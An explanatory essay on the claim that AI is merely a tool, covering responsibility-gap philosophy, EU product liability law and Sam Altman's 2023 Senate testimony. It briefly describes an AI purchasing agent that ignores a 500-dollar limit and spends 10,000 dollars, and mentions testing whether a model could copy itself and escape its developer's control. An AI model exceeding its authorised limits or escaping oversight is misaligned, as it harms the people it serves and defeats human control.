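# The claim that AI is merely a tool in debates over AI safety and liability

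## What people mean when they call AI a tool

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is merely a tool means that an AI system is an instrument of the people who make or use it, and nothing more. It recurs in legal, political and philosophical debates about who should answer when an AI system causes harm. Companies have made the claim in court and before regulators, legislators have written versions of it into statutes, and diplomats have argued over it in talks on autonomous weapons, but they have drawn different conclusions from it. A company that calls its chatbot a tool usually wants to shift attention to the person who typed the prompt. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr uses the same word to shift attention to the company, arguing that people with commercial interests built the tool and can dodge responsibility more easily the more the public humanises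 it.

### Four assertions in one word

Both uses are possible because "tool" can stand for at least four assertions. The status claim is that an AI system is not a legal or moral agent and cannot bear responsibility. The control claim is that the system does what its user directs. The user-responsibility claim is that the user, not the maker, answers for harm. The regulate-the-use claim is that law should govern applications of AI, not the underlying technology. "Maker" is a loose word because the developer who builds a system is often a different party from the deployer who puts it into service, as when a bank places another firm's chatbot on its website.

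The other three claims do not follow from the status claim, though speakers often treat them as if they did. A car, for example, is not an agent, and nobody can sue one for negligence. But a car with a jammed accelerator is not doing what its driver directs, so the control claim can fail even for a thing with no agency. If the jam injures someone, the manufacturer may have to pay, so the user-responsibility claim can fail too. And governments regulate both driving, through licences and speed limits, and the car itself, through crash standards and recalls.

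One of the remaining claims can also be true when another is false. A chainsaw's maker may be liable for selling it without a guard even if it cuts exactly where the operator points it. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite although the dog ignored every command. In English law, the status claim is even a premise for human liability. The law firm Freshfields describes the reasoning of a July 2026 legal statement this way: AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on someone who can.

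"Responsible" is also ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate four senses: being a cause of an event, having a role with tasks or duties, being liable to a legal sanction, and being morally responsible. On this account, an AI system can be a cause and can have a task, but it cannot have a legal or moral duty or be liable or blameworthy. Someone who says that the software was responsible for a crash may therefore mean only that it was a cause, which a defender of the status claim can accept.

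### The instrumental theory of technology

The tool claim draws on an older view that philosophers call the instrumental theory of technology. On this view, a technology is a means to ends that people choose and has no ends of its own. *Mind the gap* (Gunkel, 2017) assembles the theory from several writers. Martin Heidegger called it the instrumental definition and observed that it is generally taken to be the correct understanding of any device, from a hand tool to a jet airliner. Jean-François Lyotard wrote that technical devices began as "prosthetic aids for the human organs" and follow the principle of getting the most output for the least input. By that standard, one device improves on another if it achieves more or uses less energy, while questions of truth, justice and beauty are left to the people who use it.

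It follows that a human is always responsible for what a device does. Gunkel lists the designer, the manufacturer and the end-user as candidates. The theory has no rule for choosing among them, so a company that uses it to support the user-responsibility claim must add its own premise.

Defenders of the theory also have reasons for refusing to blame the machine. One goes back to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A more practical reason is that blaming the machine can hide human responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Gunkel quotes, described this problem as "the computer as scapegoat." For example, a bank clerk blames the computer for an error, everyone accepts the explanation, and nobody looks for the people whose decisions produced it.

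Gunkel thinks the theory works for corkscrews and lawn mowers but is harder to apply to machines that take the user's place. A self-driving car, for example, replaces the driver. The US road-safety regulator accepted this in February 2016, when it told Google that it would interpret "driver" to mean the self-driving system, since no occupant of Google's planned vehicle could drive it. Machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, adds a second difficulty. Thore Graepel, one of the creators of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, said that his team had no idea what moves it would come up with.

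Gunkel also discusses a failure, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter and was posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. A company spokesperson first pointed to a coordinated effort by some users. A Microsoft vice-president then apologised, but Gunkel reads the apology as accepting responsibility only for failing to anticipate the abuse, not for the messages. Gunkel finds this unsatisfying, but Microsoft conceded more than he allows, because failing to anticipate abuse that a careful developer would have anticipated is the core of an ordinary negligence claim.

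He does not conclude that such systems are moral agents. AlphaGo could not explain its moves, so people had to explain them. His examples undermine the control claim but not the status claim.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The best-known argument that the usual rules of responsibility fail for learning machines predates these systems. Andreas Matthias made it in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which the philosopher John Danaher later called "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023). Matthias had worked as a programmer, and much of his argument concerns what programmers can know.

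He begins with the premise that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. For machines, this leads to a familiar division in which the operator is responsible for the results while a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual marks the boundary because it describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one who knows how to use a candle expects it to explode.

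Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of twenty minutes. When the vehicle falls into a hole, he says, nobody is responsible for the loss and society absorbs the cost. In his second case, the vehicle steers itself and has learned from its own experience on Mars which kinds of terrain are easy to cross. The operator gave no command that led to the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle based its decision on data it gathered after it landed.

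His more everyday example is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum over the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait.

Matthias then argues that such cases result from how the technologies work, not from poor engineering. In a conventional program, a programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct each one. In a neural network, the knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so engineers can only test the network's behaviour. With reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while it is in use, so a designer who removed the errors would stop the learning. Genetic programming puts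 a layer of machine-written code between the designer and the product. Autonomous agents operate where their designer may not notice a fault until much later. Matthias describes the programmer as changing from a "coder" into a "creator" of software organisms.

He argues that human supervision will not restore control, because people use these machines where the machines are faster or better informed than a supervisor, or where no expert is available. He also argues that society will not give the machines up. The responsibility gap is the resulting, growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

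Matthias's argument is strong against the control claim but weaker on liability, partly because he deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article. Courts impose liability in many situations where the defendant did not control the event. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the elevator manufacturer might still be responsible for selling that type of elevator without adequate warning of its dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but his critics treat it as the main one.

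### The reply: people answer for the instruments they use

The main reply in the philosophical literature is that responsibility for AI is responsibility for using an instrument, even if AI systems are limited agents. People have long used limited agents as instruments, such as police dogs that search for drugs and subdue suspects. A dog can learn, act without a command and surprise its handler, but nobody speaks of a responsibility gap when it bites a bystander. Standards require the breeder and trainer to prepare the dog for its work and warn buyers of the risks, and require the handler not to take it where the danger to others is too great. Developers and users of AI can have similar duties, and stricter ones, since a developer has far more influence over a system's makeup than a trainer has over a dog's.

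This reply holds for both kinds of unpredictable system. If nobody can predict what a system will do, responsibility depends on what someone chose to use it for. Running an inscrutable chess program is harmless, but sending out an armed robot whose behaviour nobody can predict is reckless, and whoever sent it is to blame for that choice. If a system is reliable but will occasionally fail, its users are in the same position as anyone who works with a risky instrument. If everyone took proper care and harm still followed, the harm was an accident and leaves no gap in responsibility.

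Matthias and his critics disagree about what a person must control to be responsible. Matthias looks for control over the particular act, such as the wait on the 34th floor. His critics look at the decision to build or use a machine whose particular acts no one could foresee. The critics seem right for most purposes, but their reply depends on standards of care that someone still has to write. If those standards are lax, many harms will count as accidents, and the victims will bear the losses. Porter and colleagues discuss the opposite problem, called the problem of many hands, in which so many people influence a system that it is very hard to attribute responsibility fairly to any one of them.

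Other philosophers accept that there is a responsibility gap but revise the account of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide it into several gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability, which call for different remedies. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some gaps are worth having, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the psychological burden of making it. Matthias himself has come to emphasize power more than programming. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

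### Bryson's case for treating robots as products

Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) is the bluntest defence of the instrumental position. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she counts software assistants as robots. Her central premise is that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots, and determine what robots do, either directly, by specifying their intelligence, or "by specifying how they acquire their own intelligence". The last clause is in effect an answer to Matthias, because it counts choosing a learning process as a way of determining behaviour.

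Bryson's rule for liability is almost the same as the one Matthias began with. She holds that responsibility for a robot's actions should be the same "as for any other tool": the operator is ordinarily at fault for damage, but can sue the manufacturer if poor manufacturing caused the malfunction. Bryson therefore accepts the status claim, but accepts user responsibility only as a default.

She worries about moral hazard, the temptation to behave worse when someone else bears the consequences. An institution that can blame a robot will take less care. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. The ticket machines work well, perhaps in more languages than a clerk could manage, but when a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. The company has saved a salary and lowered the standard of service that a passenger can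 demand. In a later Princeton CITP post, *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, she argues that talk of "killer robots" protects the people and organisations who are the real moral actors.

Gunkel calls this approach "Instrumentalism 2.0" and objects that strict liability for whatever a learning system does could make engineers too cautious to release useful products. He grants that this caution might be welcome, as it is with medicines. The objection is about the possible effects of Bryson's rule and is no reason to think that responsibility lies elsewhere.

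### The legal ideas behind the disputes

Lawyers have working concepts for these questions, most of them older than computers. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a useful recent guide. Lavy and colleagues drafted this non-binding statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body under a senior judge, and the taskforce published it in July 2026. It covers unintended harm.

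Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not the exact sequence of events. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator could not foresee that a particular executive would miss a particular meeting, but could easily foresee that a system that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. Tom Whittaker's summary of the statement, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that a careless user is likely to be liable, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but that the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly not liable where the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. On autonomy, the statement's position is close to the reverse of the user-responsibility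 claim. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the position is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in that mode.

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a cracked brake disc. A design defect affects every item, and US courts commonly look for a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm, such as an elevator program with a rule that no one waits longer than ten minutes. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. Whittaker notes that the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software, a limit that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review.

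In law, an agent is a person or firm, such as an estate agent, that acts for another, the principal, with delegated authority. In computing, an "AI agent" is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions such as sending messages or running code. Calling it an agent does not make it one in law. A principal is bound by what a legal agent does within its actual authority, which the principal has granted, or its apparent authority, which outsiders reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. Employers are also vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work. Whittaker explains that English law does not extend this liability to software because software is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for an employee who misuses AI.

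Comparative fault divides a loss between parties who both contributed to it. If a court finds a claimant 30 percent to blame, she recovers 70 percent of her damages.

Legal personhood, which companies have, is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Porter and colleagues state that no legal system grants it to AI systems, although the European Parliament has raised the idea of "electronic persons" and some US legislators have moved to rule out AI personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and obligations that societies can separate. For example, although no one thinks a ship is conscious, maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself and a court seize and sell it, which is useful when the owner is out of reach.

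### Who pays for a 10,000-dollar mistake

Suppose a customer tells an AI purchasing agent to order personalised party invitations for no more than 500 dollars. It orders 10,000 dollars' worth and pays from her account. The invitations are worthless to anyone else. The loss might fall on the customer, the company that built and provides the agent, or the merchant, depending on how the law classifies the agent.

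| Legal treatment of the AI agent | Customer bears | Provider bears | Merchant bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's instrument | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A defective product, customer blameless | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| A defective product, customer 30% at fault | $3,000 | $7,000 | $0 |
| The customer's agent, with apparent authority | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The customer's agent, without authority | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
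| The provider's agent | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| A legal person with no assets | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

If an AI agent is its user's instrument, an order it places counts as the user's own. US law already leans this way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides for contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that it is in force in every state except New York. Its drafters reasoned in 1999 that such a program is a tool of the person who uses it, but they expected that programs might one day learn, and left courts room to adjust. The Act has an important exception. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026) interprets it, an individual can cancel a mistaken transaction if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and a provider cannot remove that right in its terms of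 service. The merchant would then have to return the money. This is one reason purchasing agents ask for confirmation before they pay, since a customer who had confirmed a total of $10,000 would have little basis for cancelling.

If the AI agent is a defective product, the customer would naturally complain about its design, because it accepted a 500-dollar limit and had no mechanism to enforce it. The provider pays, but it pays less if the customer was careless too, perhaps because she dismissed a warning about the price. In practice she might struggle to bring this claim, since product liability rules generally cover injury and property damage and often exclude purely financial loss. She might do better in contract or negligence, though she would then face any disclaimer the provider had written. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on users may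 itself be unenforceable.

Under agency law, the outcome depends on who the principal is and what the merchant could see. If the customer is the principal and the merchant received a payment credential with no visible limit, the AI agent had apparent authority and she is bound by the order. A human agent who had ignored her instructions would owe her the money, but software has no such liability, so she would need a separate claim against the provider. If the credential showed the 500-dollar limit, the merchant had no reason to believe the agent was authorized to spend more and must refund her. If a court regards the AI agent as the provider's way of performing a shopping service, the provider is liable for the botched order as it would be for a clerk's mistake.

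Giving an AI agent legal personhood but no assets is the worst result for the customer. She can win a $10,000 judgment against the agent and collect nothing, while the provider says she sued the right defendant. A post against robot personhood, published by the Aspen Institute, describes this hazard as dumping responsibility "into a pit that you cannot sue or punish". Leibo and colleagues would answer that a court could seize the agent's operating funds, much as it seizes a ship, but this would help the customer only if someone has required the agent to hold funds.

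## The European Parliament's robot resolution and the new product liability law

In its February 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked whether the most advanced robots should one day have their own legal status and pay for the harm they cause. It also disputed part of the claim that AI is merely a tool. In recital AB, one of the stated reasons for its requests, Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" of the people who make, own or operate them. Parliament used the resolution to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law, but the resolution was not itself a law.

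### Parliament's argument for new liability rules

Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and treated it as a technical property that comes in degrees. It accepted that existing law dealt with many accidents. A victim could recover damages if she could trace the robot's act to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it, and manufacturers or users could sometimes be strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. Parliament was worried about robots that learn. Two machines of the same model might behave differently because each had learned from its own experience, and a victim might then be unable to trace her injury to anyone's mistake. This is close to Matthias's responsibility gap, restated as a problem of compensation. Parliament saw a similar problem in contracts, where a machine might choose the other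 party, negotiate the terms and decide whether to perform.

The argument infers a gap in the law too quickly from the unpredictability of machines, because strict liability does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the harm. Parliament had acknowledged in recital AD that strict liability was available. Recital AH also described the EU's 1985 product liability directive as covering only manufacturing defects, although the directive defined a defect as a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect, which can include a bad design. Parliament's concern about evidence was better founded. Under the 1985 rules, the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, which is hard when the cause is in software that only the maker can inspect.

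In paragraph 56, Parliament said that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and that the trainer's share should grow with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. Parliament therefore doubted the control claim but kept the status claim. Its transport committee had suggested a similar approach to vehicles in an opinion attached to Parliament's committee report. A driver who must constantly monitor an automated car would remain entirely responsible for it, but the liability rules would need to change once a car required no monitoring.

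Paragraph 59 lists the options that Parliament wanted the Commission to study. Owners or producers might have to buy insurance, as motorists do. A fund might compensate victims whom insurance did not cover, and those who paid into it might have limited liability. A public register might link each robot to its fund. The last, long-term option was to give at least the most sophisticated robots "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage" they cause. Fortune (2016) reported on an earlier draft that referred to electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", but the adopted paragraph does not mention rights.

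The European Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017 by a wide margin, but it has published two different counts. Its press release gave 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, as did EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). Its legislative database lists 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Members also held a separate roll call on the "simple tools" recital, according to Parltrack, a database of parliamentary votes.

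### The dispute over electronic persons

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist who had drafted the report, opened the debate the day before the vote by saying that robots are not human beings and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. The European Parliament's verbatim record shows that her opponents objected for several different reasons. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of a far-right group, warned that electronic personality would free manufacturers and users from all liability, to the delight of powerful lobbies. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, feared that a car might acquire legal personality and leave its manufacturer with nothing to pay. Kaja Kallas, later Estonia's prime minister, objected that electronic personality, like strict liability, would shift responsibility away from individuals, whom she wanted to be active users of robots. Her position was closer to the user-responsibility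 claim than Lebreton's, which defended the manufacturer's liability.

The following spring, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. It had 162 signatories in April 2018, according to Hansens in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, and 257 by June. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, described the signatories as experts in robotics, AI, law, medical science and ethics. They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

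They argued that Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots and had taken its picture of them from science fiction and sensational press announcements. They also objected to the legal models on which a robot's status might be based. If robots had the status of human beings, they would hold human rights. Gizmodo quoted a passage that listed dignity, pay and citizenship among these. If a robot had the status of a company, people would have to represent and direct it, as directors do for a firm. They rejected the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else, for much the same reason.

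The word "autonomous" is also difficult to apply. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by a signatory who had attended a seminar on the question at Utrecht University, points out that even the Game of Life, a simulation that runs on a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions. It also asks how a robot could be free of outside influence if somebody had to build it. A court would have had to answer these questions before deciding which robots were electronic persons.

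Delvaux replied that the signatories had read only part of her report. She said Parliament had asked the Commission to study the consequences of a legal status for robots but had not called for one. She preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) likewise describes the proposal as an attempt to start a discussion, and the status it envisaged as similar to a company's, without human rights.

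The letter's human-rights argument is therefore weak against the text Parliament adopted, which gave electronic persons only a duty to pay. The technical argument was about the robots of 2018, and AI systems have become far more capable since. But Lebreton's objection about money does not depend on what robots can do. Like the purchasing agent with no assets, an electronic person is worth suing only if somebody has funded it. If victims can recover only what is in that fund, the maker has paid for a cap on damages. If the maker remains liable for the rest, compulsory insurance would serve the same purpose without a new legal person.

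### Why the Commission kept to the law of products

The Commission had signalled its approach before the letter appeared. In the 2017 debate, Commissioner Carlos Moedas told members that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was reviewing the product liability directive with new technologies in mind. Revising that directive was also legally easier than giving robots legal personality, because the directive already harmonised market rules. At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality at all, since its usual power to harmonise such rules is a doubtful basis for a new regime of civil law.

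The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the Commission, gave the fuller reasoning in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It argued that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that can be attributed to existing people or companies. Where it does not, the group preferred new legal duties for people to a new category of legal person. The group also urged a new strict liability regime for the operation of AI systems, according to the legal news service Out-Law. By October 2020 Parliament had come to share this view. It recommended that operators of high-risk AI be liable for the damage it causes, as The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* reported, and it stated in the same resolution that AI systems have no legal personality.

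In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One revised the product liability rules and became law. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue over somebody's carelessness, but it was not adopted.

### How the new directive treats AI

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union in 2024, replaces the 1985 directive. To see its effect, suppose a family buys a robot lawnmower that learns the layout of their garden, and a few weeks later, after an overnight software update, it injures a visiting child.

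**Software is a product.** The directive covers AI systems and other software, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and treats their developers as manufacturers. The child's parents could therefore sue the company that made the mower, and the firm that wrote its navigation software if the fault lay there. An online service that the mower needs, such as a supply of map data, counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it. Volunteers who publish free and open-source code outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a mower is liable for defects in that code. The exemption generally doesn't cover developers who take users' personal data in exchange for software, because that counts as supplying it commercially.

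Under the directive, information is not a product, which may hinder claims about chatbots. In 2021, before the directive was revised, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not the paper. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the answer was also information. The victim would reply that the software that produced it was defective. The directive does not settle which of them is right.

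**Manufacturers can be liable for what a product learns after sale.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning. Under a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The mower's maker could not escape liability by showing that the machine had learned its dangerous route in the family's garden. Matthias's programmer made much the same excuse for the vehicle on Mars, but it fails under the directive, at least where a defect has injured someone.

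**The manufacturer's control can continue after the sale.** Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer was not liable if the defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market. Under the new directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either directly or through another firm. The defence fails if the defect came from an update within that control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The mower's maker can therefore be liable if the overnight update caused the malfunction, or if it knew of a fault and didn't fix it.

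A manufacturer can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of learning systems will probably rely on this defence, which reopens part of the liability gap that the rule on learning closes. However, the defence is hard to establish because the test is the general state of knowledge, not what the particular firm knew. The test also covers knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, and member states have some freedom to withhold the defence.

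A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The parents could seek the mower's logs, its test results and the record of the update. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

**Courts can presume a defect or a cause.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the harm is typical of such a defect. The most important rule for AI covers cases so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult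 even after disclosure. In these cases, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The parents would not have to explain which part of a neural network misclassified the child as grass. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and judges will have to decide what counts as "excessively difficult".

The directive also limits the user-responsibility claim. A manufacturer cannot contract out of its liability to an injured person, so a line in the mower's terms of service making the owner responsible for all accidents would not defeat the child's claim. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the damages. If someone else's carelessness contributed to the injury, the manufacturer is still fully liable to the victim but may try to recover a share from that person afterwards.

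The legislators accepted the status claim throughout, since the directive treats an AI system as a thing with no duties of its own. But they drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the one a company usually wants when it calls its product a tool.

### Which losses it leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose warehouse robot destroys its stock must rely on contract or national law. For individuals, the outcome depends on the kind of loss. In each case in the table, a defect in an AI system caused the loss.

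| Loss to an individual | Does the directive provide compensation? |
|---|---|
| A child's broken arm | Yes |
| Medically certified psychological harm that affects general health | Yes |
| Personal files that an app destroys | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Damage to a van that serves for both work and family trips | Yes |
| Damage to a van that serves only for work | No |
| Destruction of a freelancer's client files | No |
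| An unwanted $10,000 order of party invitations | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Rejection by a discriminatory hiring system | No |
| A leak of private messages | No |

Where the table has a "no", the victim may still have a claim under another law. Data protection law may cover the leak, for example. But she loses the advantages of this directive, including liability without fault.

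According to the European Parliament's summary, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a later update or an AI system's own learning can change a product so substantially that the law treats it as new. A chatbot that went on sale in 2025 may therefore come under the new directive after a major upgrade in 2027.

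Each member state also has to adopt the directive into national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline. If a state is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private manufacturer. She would have to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state. National legislators may make the rules stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it.

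### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the losses in the lower half of the table. It dealt with fault-based claims, which a victim can bring against a careless deployer or user as well as a manufacturer. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, it would have let courts compel AI providers to disclose evidence and introduced a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

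The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to help job applicants, among others. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of an applicant who suffers discrimination when an employer uses AI to recruit. Suppose the employer had ignored an instruction that a person should check the system's rankings. The applicant would still have had to prove that failure, and that the ranking kept her from getting the job. If the failure was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, the court would have presumed that it did, though the employer could have tried to rebut this. The court's power to order disclosure might have helped her more than the presumption, because EU employment law already shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

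The Commission updated the proposal in July 2024 to match the EU's new AI Act, and increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European regulation of AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the technology industry had also been pressing for simpler rules. The official reason is therefore credible, but it does not explain why governments could not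 agree or why the Commission gave up when it did.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, was the most prominent critic of the withdrawal. He said the Commission had chosen "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin. In 2024 he had conceded that the proposal overlapped with the new product liability rules, but he thought those rules left enough loopholes to justify a second law. Parliament's consumer protection committee voted to continue work on AI liability. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that some in the industry welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation". Lawyers at Reed Smith argued in *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* that ordinary civil law and the revised product liability directive should be enough.

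Reed Smith's argument is fairly convincing for the child and the lawnmower, where the victim can sue a manufacturer without proving fault. It is much less convincing for someone who suffers a purely financial loss because a deployer carelessly used a system that wasn't defective. She can't claim under product liability law, and under ordinary civil law she may have to prove what went wrong inside a system she cannot examine. Despite resistance from Voss and others, the Commission formally withdrew the proposal, as Kroet (2025) reported that July in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. The withdrawal left claims against careless deployers largely to the national law of each member state.

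## "A tool, not a creature": Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the effect of the wording

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that people should think of GPT-4, then his company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". He also asked the government to license the most powerful AI models. An IBM executive on the same panel also called AI a tool, but concluded that Congress should not regulate the technology itself.

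### An answer about jobs

Altman made the remark in an answer about employment. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing on 16 May, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal guessed that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, called this his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman replied that the effect on jobs would be significant but hard to predict. He then said that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature, that people easily confuse the two, and that users had "a great deal of control" over how they used it. He added that GPT-4 was good at doing tasks, not jobs.

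This is a weak argument about employment, because a tool can replace workers too, as power looms replaced handloom weavers. Altman conceded moments later that GPT-4 would automate some jobs away entirely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

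Altman described AI the same way to other audiences. At a dinner with members of the House of Representatives, he stressed that AI was a tool and not a "creature", according to Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who was there. Khanna told CNN (2023) that Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype". After the hearing, reporters asked Altman how soon AI might become self-aware if Congress did not regulate it. He answered that it was very important to keep talking about AI as a tool "because it's so tempting to anthropomorphize it", Fox News reported. He said he understood the anxiety but thought self-awareness was the wrong way to think about the problem.

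This is better advice than the remark about jobs. Altman told Fox News that he would find AI scary if it could design new pathogens or hack into computers, and neither system would have to be self-aware. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons had already agreed on a similar rule against anthropomorphizing them. But his claim had broadened since the hearing earlier that day, where he had described GPT-4, a particular model with known limits. He was now recommending to reporters a way of talking about AI in general.

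### Licences, uses and ladders

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where to set the threshold, Altman said that computing power would be the easiest measure, but that he preferred to define the threshold by capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents.

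Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, saw no conflict between calling AI a tool and licensing it. When Altman mentioned the technology's downsides, Graham interjected, "But it's a tool," and Altman answered that this was why he wanted an agency. Graham then compared AI to a ladder, saying that someone who buys one that doesn't work can sue the manufacturer and that there are also standards for making ladders. He thought AI also needed a licensing agency, as nuclear power plants do.

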